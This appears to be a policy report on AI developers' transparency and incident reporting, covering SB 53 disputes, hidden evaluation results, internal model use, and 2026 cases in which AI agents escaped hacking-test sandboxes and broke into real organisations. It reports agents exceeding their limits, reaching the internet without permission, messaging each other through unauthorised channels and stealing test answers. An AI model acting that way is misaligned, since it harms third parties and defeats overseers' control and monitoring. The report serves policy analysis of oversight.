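| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release and updates | 69% |

Companies have some obvious reasons for these gaps. Several face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and they see computing power as a competitive advantage. It is more worrying that they report less about risks than about capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues note that companies can use a high capability score to help sell a model, but that reporting a risk could help someone sue them.

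The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its models are safe or its statements true. The researchers also scored the companies before SB 53 took effect, so the results mainly reflect what companies chose to disclose without it.

### Two accusations under SB 53

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards and so violating SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

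OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy.

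The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI explained its framework or changed it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If a company can reinterpret a promise in its report on the model the promise covers, the promise doesn't constrain the company much.

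The second accusation is that OpenAI's reports left out its models' risk tiers. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

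OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the foundation of its approach. The newer document, it said, explained how its practices fit the regulations. But the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that made headlines that summer when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment.

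This accusation is easier to check than the first, because anyone can search the system cards for a tier. It is harder to find out why the tiers are missing, since the public documents would look the same whether OpenAI assessed loss of control and left out the result or never made the assessment.

Neither accusation seems to have led to a penalty or ruling under SB 53 so far. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September it served OpenAI with a subpoena over the escaped models and said it was monitoring compliance with state law across the industry (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

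The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November, but the title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs that its AI agents had already got out. If a court accepts this, developers will have reason to be careful about reassuring statements even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

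### What a candid report can cost

The Midas Project based its first accusation on OpenAI's own rating of GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had rated the model just below "high", its framework would not have called for the extra safeguards, and the watchdog would have had no obvious breach to allege. The rating turned a story about a more capable coding model into one about a possible violation that could cost millions of dollars. The accusation was already public when Fortune changed its headline to stress that OpenAI disputed the claim and moved the company's denial higher in the article.

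The bad publicity came partly from the rating and partly from critics' view that OpenAI had found a danger and then failed to act on it. A company that publishes an alarming result along with the safeguards it promised gives critics less to object to. Bad publicity can therefore do some good by pushing developers to deliver those safeguards, but it does harm if they learn to avoid alarming results instead.

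SB 53 may encourage developers to write vague safety frameworks, which tell the public less but carry less legal risk. Each company chooses its own rules and is only obliged to follow them, as Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise to apply a specific safeguard above a specific test score, but it is much harder to prove that it broke a promise to take "appropriate measures".

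It is too early to tell whether hostile coverage has made reports less candid. OpenAI's behaviour since February is mixed evidence. In September it gave GPT-6 Astra a "critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, so it was still publishing bad news. It also wrote a new framework with more specific commitments than one would expect from the vague-framework argument, but published no tiers under it. OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, but that was before the dispute, and the scoring questions had also changed.

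Researchers could test whether an episode like this makes a company less candid by comparing its reports from before and after, item by item, with those of rivals that had no bad press. If the company cut back on risk results but kept publishing capability scores, fear of publicity would be a likely cause. Researchers could also track whether precise commitments disappear from the frameworks, because SB 53 makes companies publish material changes. Redactions are harder to study, because only someone with access to the full versions could see whether companies had started to black out embarrassing results as trade secrets.

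### Tests and results that stay hidden

A model card shows the results that the developer chose to publish. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in half of all runs of a test. If the developer runs the test four times, the chance of at least one safe run is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. A card that reports only a safe run would mislead readers even though its numbers are accurate. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might cover such a card, but it could be enforced only if someone found out about the other three runs.

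Outsiders could catch some of this by repeating the tests, but companies seldom publish the code and prompts needed to do so. Among the companies in the 2025 index, only AI21 Labs and IBM published them for their capability tests, and only IBM did for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer before.

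Tests that a developer never ran are even harder to detect. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer hid a result or never ran the test, and the developer decides which tests to run. SB 53 limits this choice somewhat by requiring large developers to carry out the assessments they commit to in their frameworks. But a developer that leaves a danger out of its framework can also leave it out of its transparency report.

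Pressure to publish can make the problem worse. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is concerned that developers who have to disclose unfavourable findings may examine their own practices less closely. Reporting only to a regulator reduces this pressure, but then customers and researchers don't learn the findings.

### Models used only inside the company

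AI companies now use their own models to write code, produce training data and test other models. Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use this position to distort safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the training data of its successors. Only staff and people they invite in can examine a model that stays inside the company, while customers can examine a public one.

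The paper proposes disclosures in four areas, and it considers the objections to each.

| Area | Examples of what to disclose | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their share of the company's computing power | Reveals strategy and could push rivals to move faster |
| Use | The tasks they do; how long they work without a person steering them | Reveals working methods and invites scrutiny |
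| Safeguards | How the company monitors them; how hard it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Could show attackers, or the models, how to evade it |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; which staff have access | Embarrasses companies with weak rules |

Four of the proposed items take priority because they would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

- the worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond
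- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process for its most advanced models that a human expert reviews, and how

Under the proposal, developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. This helps protect trade secrets and security, since a company can tell the public that it monitors its models without explaining how to get around the monitoring. It does less to address embarrassment because, as Charnock and colleagues admit, a company with weak safeguards may not want a regulator to know about them either.

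Some companies already disclose part of how they use their own models. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had made staff about four times as productive on average, and that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before giving it to staff widely. It also let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems, and the employee found several new weaknesses. Anthropic chose which isolated facts to publish, so outsiders can't use them to track how it uses its models from one quarter to the next.

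Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports, because regulators can later hold the written record against them. But a record deters only if somebody can compare it with the facts. California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law, so journalists and rival researchers can't check them, and state officials see only the company's own summary. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. METR has since examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission. That kind of access makes a false report much riskier.

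### Whether competition is enough

Some people would leave disclosure to the market. They expect unravelling, in which developers with good safety results publish them and the rest follow because customers are suspicious of those that don't. This approach would spare governments from deciding what a useful report contains while the technology keeps changing.

Some evidence suggests that developers will disclose information without a legal requirement. Major developers published safety frameworks before California required them. Public comparison can also prompt new disclosures. When companies first submitted reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2024, they revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 questions. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sold mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments can ask for documents and compare the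 answers. Charnock and colleagues expect that a developer may improve its internal practices when a competitor shows better ones, because it wants to be seen as the best in its class.

Scores on the index range from 14 to 95, which would be hard to explain if competition were driving disclosure across the industry. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. The five index companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. Under unravelling, the best of them would have a reason to disclose more than the others.

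IBM's score of 95 is also weaker evidence than it seems that the market leads developers to disclose. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. A company with a modest model has less to fear from a risk report and fewer secrets to protect, so we can infer little from its openness about what a frontier developer would publish voluntarily. The developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about how much they used.

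Customers also seem to reward companies for disclosing some of what the public needs to know, but not all of it. They compare capability scores, which nearly every company publishes. A buyer who wants help with spreadsheets has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone else build a weapon, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Even a perfectly informed customer might not pay more for that information, which is the best argument for a law requiring companies to publish it.

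Companies can also stop voluntary disclosure at any time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

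## Reporting AI safety incidents: the break-ins of 2026

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model without a model card, but they usually can't see when something goes wrong during a test. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations while the developers or outside evaluators were testing the models' hacking ability. Several of the victims had not noticed. California law already required developers to report "critical safety incidents", but that duty arguably covered none of these break-ins.

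In a typical test of this kind, staff put the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and give it a hacking exercise. They switch off some of the safeguards that normally stop the model from carrying out cyberattacks, so that the safeguards don't distort the measurement of its ability. A model that reaches the internet during such a test is therefore more dangerous than the version customers use.

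### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a large public platform for AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an AI agent acting on its own had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Staff found the intrusion with the help of AI-based monitoring, stopped it and told law enforcement. They had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know whose model it was. They assumed an outside attacker was using either a commercial model without its safeguards or a freely available one.

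Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had got out of a test and searched for the answers to it. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't say when. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, gives the dates. A security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

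An internal team at OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident, closed the weaknesses it knew about and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the messages or what they meant. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems within days. OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once its security staff understood it, but by then about eight weeks had passed since the first signs.

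OpenAI then released more details in stages. On 28 July it said that the models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. It also corrected the impression that the most capable model involved was awaiting release, saying it was a research prototype for internal use only. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's full one.

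A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But the public had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, lists questions for Congress to ask, beginning with whether OpenAI found the breach before Hugging Face did. The August timeline shows that Hugging Face found it first.

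### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its hacking tests that day and had found three break-ins by 24 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), so the rate was about one break-in per 47,000 runs.

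Anthropic told the victims about the three break-ins on 27 July, along with Irregular, the outside company involved in the tests. It told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and encouraged other developers to search their records too. The earliest break-in dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed any of them before the week of 27 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms*. The models had reached the internet because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

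Anthropic's search, which used an AI agent, missed a case because it left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering records for METR. The tests included a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million records and found no more. Anthropic's July statement had been incomplete even though the company had searched for break-ins, and staff found the missing case only because an outside organisation was about to examine the records.

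### Reports from two evaluators

Irregular had tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google as well. On 29 July it told OpenAI that a model had broken into a real website during one of its tests. The invented target happened to have the same name as a real domain, and a configuration error had connected the test to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and said Irregular had also communicated about related incidents at other labs, which OpenAI did not name.

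The same announcement covers a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had told them which networks they could attack but not how they could use the rest of the internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause of the incident. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour.

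AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits by using real accounts and services. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later named Claude Mythos 5 as its model in the case. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity, and published its own report the next day.

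### Meta and Google

On 5 August, Meta confirmed a break-in. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* cites a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and altered them. Meta blamed an error by Irregular, which replied that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...*, dates The Information's report to 6 August, but Reuters quoted it on the 5th. Meta promised a "full retrospective" after its investigation. It had probably known for only about a week, so nobody outside can tell whether it would have disclosed the break-in without press coverage.

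Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during tests that the evaluator Irregular ran. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had uncovered it (Sabin, 2026, *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*). Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. If so, Google knew for about seven weeks before confirming the break-ins, and during that time OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged incidents at the same evaluator.

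Google does not seem to have said directly why it kept quiet. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports Google's defence that Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it identified the target as real, that the affected organisations had been told, and that the testing procedures have since changed. These points may explain why Google considered the matter closed. The fault at Irregular was public by August, so another announcement would have done little to help other developers prevent a repeat. But the public would have learned that a fourth company's models were breaking into real systems. Anthropic and Meta could have offered similar excuses, since their incidents came from the same fault.

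Other incidents came out in the same weeks. On 16 September, Axios reported on further disclosures by OpenAI about safety incidents in its testing.

| Incident | How the developer learned of it | When | Public | What made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Its own security alert | 19–20 July | 21 July | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's |
| Anthropic: first three | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's announcement |
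| OpenAI: Irregular's test | Irregular | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: AISI's test | AISI | 3 August (OpenAI) | 4 August | Announcements by AISI and OpenAI |
| Meta: one | Probably Irregular | Late July | 5 August | The Information, then Meta's confirmation |
| Anthropic: fourth | Gathering records for METR | August | 9 September | Anthropic's announcement |
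| Google: three | Irregular | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google's confirmation |

### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers report critical safety incidents, and all three define the term in the same way. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
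2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

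California's SB 53 (text in AGORA), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) set different deadlines and fines.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred |
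| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public summary due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. All frontier developers have to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to.

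Even a reportable break-in would not have to become public. On the state's reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the yearly summaries leave out names. The advantage of this secrecy is that a confidential report harms a developer much less than a public one. This makes D small in the condition for concealment, so even a modest fine could make reporting the better choice. The larger obstacle is the law's definition of a reportable event, because a developer can be fined only for failing to report events the law covers.

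Victims and evaluators can also file reports, because the states have to accept them from members of the public. But the agencies must review reports from developers, and only "may" review reports from anyone else.

### Whether the law covered the Hugging Face break-in

Only California's law was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face break-in against the shared definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. The break-in injured nobody, and the financial damage seems to have been far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, so only the fourth kind could apply.

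The text of California's law in AGORA is broader than some press coverage suggests. KQED reported that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the fourth kind of incident in the text does not require any harm to have occurred, and it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the break-in could have qualified, but only if it met every part of the fourth definition.

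**Deception.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information. This might count as deceiving their developer, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every means available to finish the task. In July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and OpenAI's August account doesn't settle this. It describes agents communicating through channels OpenAI had not authorised and quotes one agent reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". That agent knew it might be breaking the rules, but it could have done so without deceiving anyone.

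The condition that the behaviour occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it is easier to satisfy. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI set out to test hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment and never planned for an attack on a real company.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage somewhat, and a break-in that hurt nobody is far less serious than one that kills 50 people. One could argue that the incident still qualifies, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as two of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and both occurred here on a smaller scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But the law does not specify how much the risk has to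 rise, or compared with what.

All three parts have to hold, so doubts about each one compound. If a lawyer gave each a 60% chance of holding, and the three were independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Covino and colleagues also think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in all three states.

A developer also has to make this judgement before it has all the facts. If California's deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face, it would have fallen on 4 August, about three weeks before OpenAI published its full findings on 26 August. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a developer establish deception or increased risk before it has to report, though reports are meant to help the authorities find out such things. A developer that would rather stay silent can resolve each doubt in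 its own favour, much as authors do with "substantial AI assistance", and the state can disagree only if it hears about the incident some other way.

OpenAI may have reported the break-in to California anyway. The public would not know, because the report would be confidential.

The case for a duty to report is even weaker for the other break-ins. The models in Irregular's tests had internet access by mistake and mistook real targets for simulated ones, so they were not obviously deceiving anyone. The fourth definition also covers only the developer's "controls or monitoring", and the limits of a test that Irregular or AISI runs arguably belong to the evaluator.

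### What a broader duty might have caught

The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May would not have counted under the current definition either, because as far as anyone knew, nobody had been hurt and no outside company had been attacked. If California had required developers to report any unauthorised internet access by a model within 15 days, a report would have been due by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it, and the leaders who handled the July outage might then have known what the earlier team had seen.

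That would have worked only if the team had recognised what it was looking at and passed it on. The three deadlines depend on what "the developer" has discovered or learned, which may be unclear in a large company when one team holds the evidence and another makes the decision. New York's and Illinois's laws are somewhat stricter, because the deadline starts to run when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if nobody has reached a formal conclusion.

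SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that such an incident has taken place. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, too. An engineer who had only noticed odd behaviour in a training run would probably not have had enough evidence to use either route.

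State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but that the work isn't finished. From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This would not fix the definition of a critical safety incident, which the department does not have to review.

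Two of the three laws have yet to take effect. The governor signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The legislature therefore wrote it without knowing of the break-ins. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York's new office can write rules for requesting more information after a critical safety incident. Such rules would produce fuller reports, but would not help with incidents outside the definition of a critical safety incident. No federal law requires developers to report incidents involving internal models, according to Covino and colleagues.

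### The European duties

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and doesn't depend on whether a model was deceptive. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

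The EU's voluntary code of practice turns this into deadlines for an initial report. A developer that has signed the code has two days to report if its model helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in fits the cybersecurity category far better than it fits any of the American definitions. If the count began on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to tell the AI Office.

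The European duties also have gaps. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The Act regulates models that a provider has put on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, but an internal prototype did most of the damage. A developer could also argue that a break-in with no lasting damage, like Google's, was not serious.

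Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in the United States. The AI Office would normally keep the reports confidential, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. American officials could therefore learn from the Commission about an incident that a company in California never had to report to them.

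### Whether the disclosures were unravelling

Four developers admitted to break-ins within two months, in nearly the reverse of the order expected from unravelling, which starts with whoever has the best news. OpenAI, with probably the worst case, was the first developer to disclose. Google, whose model reportedly stopped once it recognised its targets as real, was the last of the four. A developer with a clean record could have announced it, but nobody outside could have checked. Anthropic came closest to such an announcement when it reported that a search of 481 million records had found nothing further, but it had already had to correct an earlier search.

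The disclosures mainly spread knowledge from one company to the next. Hugging Face's announcement let OpenAI connect the strange activity in its own systems with a known break-in. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic before it alerted the other labs. Until 23 July, Anthropic knew of nothing to hide because it had not looked, like the sellers in the apple market who had never counted their apples.

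Disclosing second may also have been easier. OpenAI had to announce what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", while Fortune introduced Anthropic's disclosure as the second of its kind that month. In most of the later cases, another party could also share the blame. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests. If each admission makes the next one less remarkable, D falls as more companies disclose, and others may follow even if nobody thinks worse of those who stay silent.

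Anthropic's first disclosure is the best evidence in the sequence that a developer will voluntarily report bad news. The victims had noticed nothing, no law clearly required a search, and Anthropic could have avoided the problem by not looking. The decision was not necessarily selfless, because Anthropic may have expected OpenAI's experience to prompt questions from reporters and officials.

OpenAI had less choice about disclosing. Hugging Face had brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement, and it had a detailed log of the attack. It did not know who was responsible and might never have found out. But discovery was likely enough, and hiding a known attack on another company serious enough, that even a company that placed no value on honesty would have done better to disclose.

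#### Victims, evaluators and reporters

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have detected a break-in and announced it before the developer did. It is a technology company with its own AI-based monitoring, and the attack was unusually large. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice, so neither developers nor the public can count on victims to find most incidents. Even Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it. Victims that do notice a break-in may also prefer not to announce it, because that would tell their customers that their security failed. The victims in the Anthropic and Google cases have stayed anonymous.

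Only Irregular knew about cases at several developers. It told the developers but seems to have left them to decide whether to tell the public. This is understandable, because they are its customers and the incidents also reflected badly on its own work. AISI, which is part of the British government and doesn't depend on developers for its income, published a report on its own failed test within a week of detecting the problem. The evidence is thin, with only one case of each kind, but it suggests that what the public learns about incidents depends partly on who paid the evaluator.

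Reporters brought out the last developer's incidents and were at least involved in bringing out Meta's. Once a newspaper has the story, a company gains almost nothing by denying it, so it confirms it. But reporters need sources, so an incident is more likely to come out when more people know about it. In Google's case, those people included staff at Google, at Irregular and at three victims. If each of these five groups had a 10% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one would was 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A developer can hide an incident much more safely when only one of its teams knows about it.

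#### What disclosure and silence cost

Disclosing first hurt OpenAI, although it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the disclosure and how much from the break-in. Reuters reported that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. California then subpoenaed and sued it, and OpenAI's August report describes in detail the kind of missed signs that the lawsuit alleges. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as most reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

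Google's silence brought it some bad press. TechSpot wrote in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months", which is a little unfair if Google first heard of the break-ins in late July. But Google had avoided the August coverage, when the subject was new, and it faces no obvious fine for staying silent. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that customers now give more weight to security when they choose a supplier. If customers blame the whole industry, silent and honest companies both suffer some of the damage, and neither gains much by its choice.

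In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had escaped a test, KQED observed that silence from Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean that nothing had happened. Two of them did turn out to have had incidents. The others may have searched their records and found nothing, found something and not disclosed it, or never searched. Those that never searched have nothing to report under any of these laws, because every deadline starts only when the developer learns of an incident.

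## How other fields reward people who report themselves

The state laws on AI incidents punish developers for staying silent, but a law can also reduce the fine for people who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the reduction should be. Suppose the fine for breaking a rule is 100 and the authority finds one violation in five. A violator who says nothing faces an expected fine of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the fine is only 19 for those who report themselves, reporting is slightly better than staying silent.

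The lower fine hardly weakens deterrence. Before the offer, firms broke the rule if they gained more than 20 by doing so, and now they break it if they gain more than 19. The authority can narrow that gap by setting the lower fine at 19.99.

Self-reporting can also save the authority money, because it doesn't have to look for people who have come forward. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms break the rule. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 200 firms at random, or one in five. With self-reporting, the 300 violators report, and the authority examines one in five of the remaining 700, or 140 firms. It has to keep examining them because violators report only if they might otherwise be caught. The authority carries out 60 fewer examinations, but it collects about 240 more payments, because every violator pays instead of one in five. In this example, the scheme saves money only if collecting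 a payment costs less than a quarter as much as an examination.

How much enforcement effort a confession saves depends on how the authority finds violations. If the police know about a crime but not who committed it, a confession ends the search. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the reduction in punishment should be large if the police have little evidence when the person confesses, and small if they already have a lot. But if officers stand at the roadside watching for illegal turns, confessions save almost nothing, because the police need the same number of officers to watch everyone else.

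Many violators don't report. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that penalty reductions are often too small, and that some people underestimate the risk of being caught or don't know they have broken a rule. Others know that they are unusually hard to catch. If the fine is 100, or 19 for those who report, a firm that puts its chance of being caught at 5% expects to lose only 5 by staying silent, so it won't report.

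### When reporting also brings bad publicity

In this model, a firm that reports pays the reduced fine and loses nothing else. Suppose that bad publicity also costs the firm 10 whenever the violation comes out, whether the firm reports it or the authority finds it. Staying silent costs 0.2 × (100 + 10) = 22 on average, while reporting costs 19 + 10 = 29. The firm stays silent unless the authority cuts the fine for reporting below 12.

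| Cost of publicity | Expected cost of silence | Reduced fine must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 28 | No fine is low enough |

If publicity costs a firm 25 or more, the firm has no reason to report even if the authority waives the whole fine. The authority could then raise the fine for silence, find more violations, or keep reports confidential. With publicity at 40 and a fine of 200, silence costs a firm 48 on average, so firms report if the authority charges them less than 8. If publicity costs 10 and only firms that are caught face it, the authority can charge up to 22 for a report. Confidentiality therefore lets the authority charge reporting firms more, but customers and neighbours don't learn what the firm did.

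### Pilots who report to NASA

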